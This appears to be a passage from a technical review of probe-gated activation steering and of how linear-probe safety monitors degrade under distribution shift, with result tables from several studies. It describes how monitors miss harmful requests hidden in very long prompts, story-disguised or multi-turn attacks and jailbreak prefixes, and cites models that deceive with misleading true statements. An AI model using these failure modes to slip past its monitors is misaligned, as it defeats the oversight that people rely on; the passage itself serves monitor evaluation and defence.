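Changing the threshold didn't make the probe gate pass on Llama. At the 75th percentile, the gate kept 91% of the intervention's benefit but also 63% of its downside. At the 97.5th, it kept 54% of the benefit and 19% of the downside. On Qwen, the gate passed at thresholds from the 85th to the 95th percentile and failed at looser and stricter ones.

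The comparison with weaker constant steering is the fairest test of the gate, because an operator can also lose fewer correct answers by reducing the steering strength. The probe gate had the larger benefit in all three models, but the comparison has no confidence intervals, and the Qwen result depends on a loss of four correct answers out of 472.

An operator should measure e and d only on cases where the gate fires, because steering can have a different effect on the cases it misses. The entropy gate fired on 78% of Llama's uncertain errors but kept 90% of the benefit of steering. Steering therefore produced extra abstentions on about 51% of the errors the gate flagged and 20% of those it missed.

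The same was true of the harm from steering. By design, the entropy gate fires on roughly 10% of the questions that the model answers correctly, but these accounted for almost half of the harm on Llama. If steering had harmed them at the average rate of 7.5%, the gated harm would have been 0.75 points, but it was 3.4. The benign cases that trigger a gate may be those that most resemble target cases, so steering can change them more easily.

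The success rate also varies between kinds of error. Constant steering raised abstention on confident errors by only 5 points on Llama, 4 on Qwen and 2 on Gemma. Llama made 180 uncertain and 259 confident errors, so its abstention rose by about 21 points across both groups, compared with 44 on uncertain errors alone. A gate that detected every confident error would still be of little use with this steering vector.

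### A gate compared with random skipping

A gate can reduce side effects simply by steering less often. To find out whether it matters which cases the probe selects, a tester can compare the gate with one that skips the same share of cases at random. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) made this comparison for models that reason at length about maths problems.

VERS adds a fixed vector at paragraph breaks so that the model continues its solution instead of stopping to check it. On Qwen3-1.7B, this shortened answers to GSM8K problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, possibly because the model skipped checks it needed.

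Few checks were useful in this sense. In 1,000 unsteered solutions, 1.8% of the passages in which the model expressed doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 41% left a right answer unchanged. Vitenko trained a probe, with an AUROC of 0.84, to predict at each paragraph break whether a useful check would come next. When the probe predicted one, the gate switched steering off at that break and the next three.

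On 400 hard questions with four samples each, the gated version was 1.0 point less accurate than random skipping, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +0.6. It also saved fewer tokens, 20.1% versus 29.5%. The probe could predict to some extent which checks would be useful, but acting on its predictions did not improve the results.

One reason could be that useful checks are rare. If a useful check followed 1.8% of breaks, a gate with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% would be right about one in ten times it fired. Vitenko also notes that steering changes the later activations, which the probe has to read during generation. The test covers only one gate and doesn't show that selective steering is impossible.

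Liu's medical experiment had no control that skipped steering at random. The gated versions may therefore have avoided damage because they steered fewer tokens or steered less strongly, rather than because the probe picked the right tokens.

### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

The harm rate d depends on which inputs the operator tests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied ungated steering that makes models more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the main tests, the training data also included harmful requests with proper refusals, so that the methods would preserve those refusals.

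The methods passed most of the usual checks, largely preserving fluency, general knowledge, maths performance and safety on plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé then prefixed 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safety scores come from a classifier that rates responses for harm, and higher scores are safer.

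| Method | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 84% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | 92% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe's weights | 94% | 87% | 25% |
| Supervised steering vector | 88% | 98% | 36% |
| ReFT-r1 | 89% | 94% | 32% |
| Partial orthogonalization | 93% | 94% | 30% |

With jailbreaks, safety fell by 19 to 30 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 5 to 18 points on the other three models. For the difference of averages on Llama, the loss was 4 points on plain harmful requests and 28 with jailbreaks, so an operator who tested only plain requests would have underestimated the loss by a factor of seven.

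Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. There, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could therefore have a similar effect on harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt.

A gate would prevent this damage only if it didn't fire on the disguised requests. If it reads the same activations, it could easily misclassify those requests as harmless and switch the steering on.

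### Where gated steering helps

The clearest successes are still CAST, which made a model refuse harmful prompts, and Fereidouni and colleagues' combination of gates, which reduced toxic text. Steering a model to refuse or change its tone may be easier than steering it to reason correctly.

Liu's control experiment is consistent with this. The steering code that had failed on medical questions raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline prompts from four to nine at its best setting. The refusal vector also had almost no overlap with the vectors for medical errors. Liu suggests that a model commits to refusing at the first token, whereas a correct medical answer depends on many reasoning steps. This explanation of when steering works is still a hypothesis because it rests on a comparison of only two behaviours.

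The choice of edit matters even for these easier behaviours, as BarrierSteer's advantage over fixed edits with the same triggers showed.

If steering can't correct an error, the operator can still use a probe to withhold answers or choose among them. Liu trained another probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Its AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, but withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Generating ten answers and keeping the one with the highest score raised accuracy by 5.3 points but took ten times the compute for generation. Neither method edits activations, so both avoid the damage that steering caused.

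## Why can a distribution shift defeat a probe?

A distribution shift is any difference between the data an operator used to tune a gate and the data the gate receives in use. The calibration methods described earlier cannot detect a shift, because they use only the tuning data. The damage depends on how the shift changes the probe's scores.

### A gate with two bell curves

Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for benign requests and mean 3 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 2.33, the gate fires on 1% of benign requests and 75% of harmful ones. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

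The table shows what happens if the scores move and the threshold doesn't.

| Change | Mean, harmful | Mean, benign | True positives | False positives | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 0 | 75% | 1% | 0.983 |
| Harmful scores fall | 1.5 | 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.856 |
| Benign scores rise | 3 | 1.5 | 75% | 20% | 0.856 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 4 | 1 | 95% | 9% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 2 | −1 | 37% | 0.04% | 0.983 |

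If all scores fall, this gate fails open, meaning it fires less often than the operator set it to. If they all rise, it fails closed, meaning it fires more often. In both cases the AUROC stays at 0.983 because the order of the scores doesn't change, so an evaluation that reports only AUROC would not reveal the problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* avoids accuracy as a measure partly because thresholds aren't comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data.

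Moving the threshold restores the gate's original performance if all scores have shifted by the same amount, but no threshold can restore it if the gap between the classes has narrowed. For example, if harmful scores are now centred on 1.5, lowering the threshold to 0.83 brings the true positive rate back to 75%, but the gate then fires on 20% of benign requests.

### The probe learned a correlate

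A correlate is a feature that accompanies the property in the training data without being the property. Suppose every harmful training prompt is rude and every harmless one is polite. Suppose also that one coordinate of the activation tracks harm, another tracks rudeness, and the two always have the same value in the training data. On every training prompt, a probe gives the same score whether it reads only the harm coordinate, only the rudeness coordinate, or the average of the two.

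The usual penalty on the squared length of w favours averaging the two coordinates, because the weights (½, ½) have squared length ½, whereas using either coordinate alone gives squared length 1. For polite harmful requests, the harm coordinate still averages 3 but the rudeness coordinate averages 0, so the average score is 1.5 and the true-positive rate drops from 75% to 20%. Rude but harmless requests also score 1.5 on average, so their false-positive rate rises to 20%.

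Real activations have thousands of coordinates rather than two, so probes with identical training scores can differ in many more ways. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained one of the probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* on 1,116 statements, using activations with 4,096 coordinates. One could add at least 2,980 independent directions to such a probe's weights without changing its score on any training statement, so the training data can't show which of the resulting probes will work on other data.

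Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a clear case of a distribution shift defeating a probe. Following a design by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA-30B to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were trained on six topics, such as cities and animals, and tested on a seventh. When the seventh topic was scientific facts, they were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

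Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A probe that had learned "true and contains no negation" would label every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. The actual accuracy was lower, which suggests that the probes partly classified the statements as if the "not" were absent.

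Adding some negated statements to the training data didn't make Levinstein and Herrmann's probes accurate on other negated statements. They trained new probes on all seven topics, including the un-negated version of every test statement, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts in the test set was still only 53% to 60%.

They also argue that the problem is hard to avoid with labelled data. A developer can label only statements that are clearly true or false, which excludes much of what people disagree about. Among the statements that can be labelled, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these would have done well on the original test. Better datasets can rule out some correlates, but ruling out all of them would require statements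 that nobody can label reliably.

A probe can be accurate even when the model doesn't represent the property being probed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which the property was absent from the activations. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the property's label was uncorrelated with another feature, and it rose as the correlation became stronger.

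A developer can at least include examples that break a suspected correlation. In the sycophancy data of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the reply agrees with a true claim. A probe that has only learned to recognise agreement misclassifies those examples.

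### Later answers to the negation problem

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in activation space. They approximate the activation for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Along t_P, true statements lie on the positive side of the average if they are affirmative and on the negative side if they are negated.

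For a linear probe, let g = w·t_G and q = w·t_P. The average gap between true and false statements is 2(g + q) for affirmative statements and 2(g − q) for negated ones. Training on affirmative statements alone rewards a large g + q but doesn't constrain how that sum is split between g and q. If the affirmative gap is 3, as in the bell-curve model, and g equals q, the negated gap is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. If g is zero instead, the negated gap is −3 and the AUROC is 0.017, so the probe scores the false statement above the true one in nearly every negated pair.

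Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the problem to the language model instead of the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.5 on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A gate needs an AUROC far above 0.5.

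Most recently, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's robustness to distribution shift depends on its layer. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero. Only the middle-layer probes handled negation well.

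The balance between the two directions changes in the same way. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and after that t_G dominated. Bao and colleagues also used one layer per model, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the failures they attribute to the model might disappear at a later layer.

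These results show that the negation failure isn't inevitable, but we can't tell from them which single cause, if any, explains Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because the later studies changed several things at once. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were nonlinear, read some of the last layers of an older model and were trained on negated examples from only one topic, and the later studies differed in all of these ways. A probe might also still learn something that only correlates with truth. When Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The activations evidently contain features that track truth only within one topic.

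### Inputs from a region without training data

A linear probe gives a score to every possible activation, however far that activation is from the training data. The sigmoid of that score can be close to 0 or 1, so a confident output doesn't mean that the training data included anything similar.

Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements that require more steps to check. One task uses two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," and another uses five. A probe trained on two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city ones, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information that the first probe's direction didn't capture. Poulis and colleagues think the model handles two cities by comparing two facts, a shortcut that doesn't work for longer lists.

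In the bell-curve model, suppose a new kind of request makes up 20% of harmful traffic and the probe scores it like a benign request. The gate still catches 75% of the familiar kinds but only 1% of the new one, so its overall true-positive rate is 60%. The operator would see nothing unusual in the scores of benign requests.

### The label changes its meaning

A developer may train a probe on one label and use it for another. Lie detectors are commonly based on truth probes, which assumes that deceptive statements are false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. A gate that detects falsehood perfectly would correctly classify such a statement as not false and so miss the deception.

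The same words can also deserve different labels in different situations. Bürger and colleagues describe a buyer asking an estate agent about insects in a house. The agent says there is no problem, which is true in one version and a lie in the other, where the house has termites. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses a test set of 27 such pairs, in which the questions and answers are identical and only the description of the situation differs. A probe can therefore succeed only if the activations for the answer carry information from that description.

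Labels can also change because an operator changes the rules. Suppose the imagined service with 100 harmful requests among 100,000 adopts a policy that forbids a type of request it previously allowed. If 100 requests are of this type and they score like benign requests, the gate fires on about 76 of the 200 requests now considered harmful. Its true-positive rate falls from 75% to 38%, even though the requests and their scores are the same as before.

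### Length, format and token position

A score that combines many tokens depends on how long the text is. Suppose the gate averages token scores, and the tokens of a harmful request average 3. If a user pastes the request into a harmless document of equal length whose tokens average 0, the combined score is centred on 1.5. If the spread stays the same, the true-positive rate falls to 20%.

A gate that uses the highest token score has more chances to fire on longer texts, so a threshold calibrated on short texts can cause too many false alarms on long ones.

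Formatting can affect a probe even when the user's words stay the same. Chat systems surround each message with markers that the user doesn't see. In the high-stakes training data for *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, these markers made up 53% of the tokens and were the same in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio excluded them from the average. If they had kept the markers, the markers would have made up a smaller share of longer conversations, and the average would have varied with length for a reason unrelated to stakes.

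Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with statements inside a template that asks "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions learned from the two formats were nearly at right angles. Very different directions can still separate the same data, so they also tested the plain-statement probes on the template. For simple facts, performance dropped sharply at some layers but not others, while for counting tasks it was consistently much worse. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where the truth directions appear, so the change in the last token doesn't explain the difference.

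Token position can also cause a mismatch. Liu's medical probe was trained on the last token of finished responses but was then used to score every token.

### The intervention moves later activations

Steering can itself cause a distribution shift. LiSeCo, for example, trains its probes on activations from an unedited model, but during steering, every controlled layer after the first can receive activations that an earlier edit has changed.

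Suppose that a gate checks every token and that steering lowers all later scores by 1. The true-positive rate on those tokens would fall from 75% to 37%, so the gate would stop steering about half of the harmful responses it had begun to steer. Those responses may still contain harmful content that the probe no longer detects because of the steering. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured, and steering could equally raise the scores.

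Placing the probe below the edited layers avoids the direct effect of steering, because the lower layers don't receive the edit. Steering still affects the probe indirectly, since it changes which tokens the model generates and every layer processes those tokens in the next pass. CAST avoids both effects by checking only the prompt, before any steering begins.

### A different model under the same probe

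A probe's weights apply to the activation coordinates of one particular model. If a developer replaces Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.2-3B, the old probe can't run, because the activations have 3,072 coordinates instead of 4,096. An update that keeps the number of coordinates the same is more dangerous, because the probe still produces scores that may be wrong.

Training can rotate the direction along which harmful and benign activations differ. If the direction rotates by an angle θ and the spread stays the same, the gap along the probe's old weights shrinks from 3 to 3·cos θ. A 60-degree rotation halves the gap to 1.5, which again gives a true-positive rate of 20%.

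Bao and colleagues show that a probe's performance depends heavily on the model's training. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained new probes on statements about animals, the probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Their negation results also come from new probes trained for each model, so even an operator who retrains the probe after an update can't assume that it will generalise as the old one did.

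### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that helps to sort these cases. Let S be the old (source) data, T the new (target) data, and H the class of classifiers under consideration, here all linear probes on one layer. For every probe h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The term ε_S(h) is the probe's error rate on the old data, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the new data.

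Any two probes in H make different decisions on some share of inputs, and this share can change between the old inputs and the new ones. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest such change over all pairs of probes in H.

The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any probe in H can achieve. It is small only if a single probe works well on both sets of data.

To prove the bound, let h* be the probe that achieves λ. On the new data, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½·d(S, T) higher than on the old data. On the old data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

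In the rudeness example, with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the gate's error rises from 13% to 40% when harmful requests become polite. The divergence term accounts for this increase. A probe that reads only the harm coordinate, with a threshold of 1.5, has an error of 6.7% both before and after the shift, so λ is at most 13.4%. A probe that applies the gate's threshold of 2.33 to the harm coordinate alone never disagrees with the gate on the old data, but disagrees with it on 27% of the new data, equal to the increase in the gate's error.

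An operator can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but the guarantee then needs an extra term for sampling error:

4·√((2D·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

Here m is the number of inputs in each sample, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For linear probes with 4,096 weights and a constant, D is 4,097. At 95% confidence, a million inputs from each source give an extra term of 1.38, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 260 million inputs from each source. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for certifying a gate.

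The bound also concerns total error, which can be low despite many misses when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that never fires misses every harmful request but has a total error of only 0.1%. To learn anything about misses, an operator has to apply the bound to a mixture that gives harmful requests more weight.

### Why more data can't remove the joint error

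More data from the old distribution can improve the estimate of ε_S(h) and help a developer find a better probe for that distribution. It can't change λ, which depends on the true error rates of every probe on both distributions, not on sample size.

Suppose the inputs keep their old distribution but the correct label changes for a share r of them. On each of those inputs, a probe must be wrong under either the old label or the new one. So ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) is at least r for every probe h, and λ is also at least r. If the new policy relabels 10% of inputs, a probe that was perfect before is now wrong 10% of the time, and training it on more examples with the old labels would not reduce that error.

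Unlabelled new data don't help in this case. Suppose two services receive the same requests, but only one has adopted the new policy. Their activations, scores and estimated divergence are identical, so any method that uses only this information must reach the same conclusion about both. Yet the gate's error is zero at one service and 10% at the other. Someone has to label new examples, or at least know that the policy has changed.

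Making the old and new activations look more alike isn't a general solution either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower bound on the joint error, across old and new data, of any method that learns such representations. A small divergence between the two sets of activations helps little if no single probe fits both sets of labels.

### When a probe should transfer

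Transfer is most plausible when the same rule determines the correct label before and after the shift, and a linear probe can express that rule. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the joint error is then zero. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one user's email and applied to another's. The emails differ, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam.

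The training data must also give the developer a reason to pick the right probe from the many that fit. For this, the variety of the examples matters more than their number. A developer can't tell a probe for harm from a probe for rudeness using a million prompts that are both harmful and rude, but can do so with a modest number of polite harmful prompts and rude harmless ones.

The truth probes of Bürger and colleagues show that such transfer is possible. They trained the probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated English statements. Their method uses the general truth direction and adjusts for negation. It classified German translations only a few percentage points less accurately than the English originals. It also correctly classified 94% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies the model produced in role-play scenarios, such as the one with the estate agent.

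Ordinary logistic regression was about as accurate as this method on unseen topics, at 95% compared with 94%. On the role-play replies, logistic regression was only 79% accurate, with a standard deviation of 8 points across training runs. Both methods were trained on the same data, and their similar scores on unseen topics gave no indication of which would be more accurate under the larger shift.

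## How much do gates lose when inputs or models change?

When inputs or models change, gates lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their detections. A simple linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of short cyber-attack requests and 99% of those placed inside very long prompts. When only the model changes, the failures measured so far are mostly extra false alarms.

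### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data and applied it unchanged to nine test sets, all of which differed in some way from the training and validation data. They made long prompts by placing a request before, after or between whole code repositories. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, whereas the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

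The table gives error rates in per cent. The disguised attacks are requests that another Gemini model rewrote as part of a story. The last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the request.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
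| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, highest rolling average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The two highest miss rates on long attacks occur because harmless tokens dilute the signal from harmful ones. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

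Probes that take a maximum instead flagged too many harmless inputs. The linear probe that uses the highest moving average missed few long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long benign prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Another design based on maxima flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It was trained without long prompts, yet it handled them about as well as an ordinary attention probe that was trained on them and cost 22 times as much to train. Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a design that performed about as well as theirs.

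The probe's design affected error more than the choice of training run. In a typical run, the weighted error over all nine test sets was 6.4% for the averaging linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. Using validation data to pick the best of 100 runs typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

Two shifts remained difficult. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. That was three times its miss rate on short attacks, although its training data included multi-turn ones. The probe also missed 42% of the disguised attacks. The disguise took one attempt per request, and a more elaborate attack that adapted after failed attempts did not work significantly better. On a third set, which used publicly known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.4%, compared with 70% for the averaging linear probe.

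No classifier was best on every test. The individual error rates have no error bars, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong, so small differences between designs mean little.

### Deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy

Two probes from 2025 show how much detection at a fixed false-positive rate can vary. The high-stakes probe described earlier, from McKenzie and colleagues, caught only 43% of cases on its test sets at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues missed only 4% of deceptive responses on one dataset, with a threshold that flagged 1% of control responses. Its AUROC against the control responses was above 0.998. The control responses came from conversations unrelated to deception, so the result doesn't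 show how often the probe would flag an honest answer in a situation that invites lying.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares probes on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data for three behaviours in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, the AUROC of a logistic probe that averages over tokens fell from 1.000 on held-out examples from the training source to 0.706 on role-play scenarios. For high-stakes requests, the same kind of probe fell from 0.993 on synthetic prompts to 0.774 on real multi-turn conversations. For sycophancy, the best probe fell from 0.976 on factual claims to 0.879 on arithmetic.

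The drop was smallest when the new data had the same form as the old. The arithmetic examples use the same template as the factual ones, in which a professor states a belief and the model agrees or disagrees. Similarly, most of the deception probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the 27 pairs described in the previous section. In those pairs, as in the training examples, only the situation makes an answer deceptive, whereas in the role-play scenarios the wording of the answer differs between the honest and deceptive versions.

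Model size alone is unlikely to explain why Bajwa and Poesio's probes did worse than the 2025 ones, although Bajwa and Poesio suggest it as the reason. The 2025 probes read 70-billion-parameter models, and McKenzie and colleagues' probe, for instance, had an AUROC of about 0.96 on the same real conversations. But when McKenzie and colleagues tried the same probe on models of different sizes, its AUROC rose only from 0.887 with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 with 70 billion.

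### Two probes that kept more of their performance

Describing activations differently can make a probe more robust. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. With 300 anchors, an ordinary linear probe receives a list of 300 angles for each input. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so the developer doesn't have to choose a layer.

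One task was to predict, after a model had written 128 tokens of a solution, whether its final answer would be correct. The probes were trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on the school-level problems in GSM8K. The average AUROC over four models fell from 77.9% on MATH to 63.0% on GSM8K for standard probes, and from 81.8% to 75.3% for anchored probes.

Anchors didn't help probes transfer between two safety datasets. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe responses to prompts from either BeaverTails or Toxic-chat, a set of real user conversations, and tested them on the other set. Anchored probes averaged 77.9% and standard probes 78.3%. Both averaged over 91% on data from the set they were trained on. Toxic-chat conversations were relatively far from the BeaverTails anchors, so the anchors may have covered the new data poorly.

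A frozen probe sometimes remains useful without any special design. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studies binding errors, in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. The prompts assign a task to each of eight entities, insert irrelevant text and then ask for one entity's task. A probe decodes the correct task from the model's activations, so if its output differs from the model's answer, the answer is probably wrong.

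Ravulapalli and colleagues compared this signal with the model's own confidence as a way to detect errors. On familiar data, the probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.120 across six models. With unfamiliar vocabulary, new filler text or a different amount of interference, the average advantage was still 0.100, and it was positive for every model under each of these shifts. In two tests that each combined two shifts, the probe for one model had a lower AUROC than the model's confidence, by 0.081 and 0.149. That probe had the smallest advantage of the six on familiar data.

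These figures measure a lead over another detector, so both detectors could have become worse while the gap stayed the same. The task is also artificial and needs only a one-token answer. In a separate experiment without these shifts, Ravulapalli and colleagues used the disagreement to gate steering, and accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points.

The next table collects the main results for changed inputs. AUROCs are on a scale from 0 to 1.

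| Model and probe | Shift | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cyber-attacks, linear average | Short to very long prompts | Attacks missed | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cyber-attacks, highest rolling average | Short to very long prompts | Attacks missed | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cyber-attacks, highest rolling average | Short prompts to conversations | Attacks missed | 8.6% | 26.3% |
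| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deception | Simple facts to role-play | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high stakes | Synthetic prompts to real conversations | AUROC | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sycophancy | Factual claims to arithmetic | AUROC | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Four models, correct solutions, standard probe | MATH to GSM8K | AUROC | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Four models, correct solutions, anchored probe | MATH to GSM8K | AUROC | 0.818 | 0.753 |
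| Six models, binding errors | One change in the prompt | AUROC lead over model confidence | 0.120 | 0.100 |

### A fixed probe on an updated model

A standard probe doesn't carry over between unrelated models, even if their dimensions match. Bakker and Louizos found that standard probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than guessing, although the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length.

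Successive versions of one model are usually much closer. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan tested frozen probes after fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, and after quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Duan calls a probe stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. According to Shire and Kim, fine-tuning often made probes stale. The median change in AUROC was −0.037 over 720 tests with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC over 42 tests.

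These criteria don't involve the gate's threshold, which can become wrong even when AUROC stays the same, as the bell-curve example showed. Shire and Kim therefore measured whether a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts before an update still flags 1% afterwards.

In one study, researchers trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign examples. They set each probe's threshold on 1,000 or 5,000 further benign prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They defined the gate as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and failing open if the rate fell by at least half.

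The main results cover 18 test cases from 16 updates, because Shire and Kim tested two of the updates on two datasets. The first phase consists mostly of updates from a base model, which only continues text, to a version that follows instructions. The second phase covers later releases and individual training steps. In the table, SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The false-positive column gives the rate after the update divided by the rate before.

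| Update | Dataset | False positives, after ÷ before | True positives, before | True positives, after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **First phase** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | −0.0058 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | −0.0039 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | +0.0014 |
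| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 42.0% | 54.1% | +0.0048 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% | 79.8% | +0.0050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41.1% | 53.5% | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | +0.0040 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 38.0% | 57.0% | +0.0043 |
| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | −0.0002 |
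| **Second phase** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | −0.0043 |
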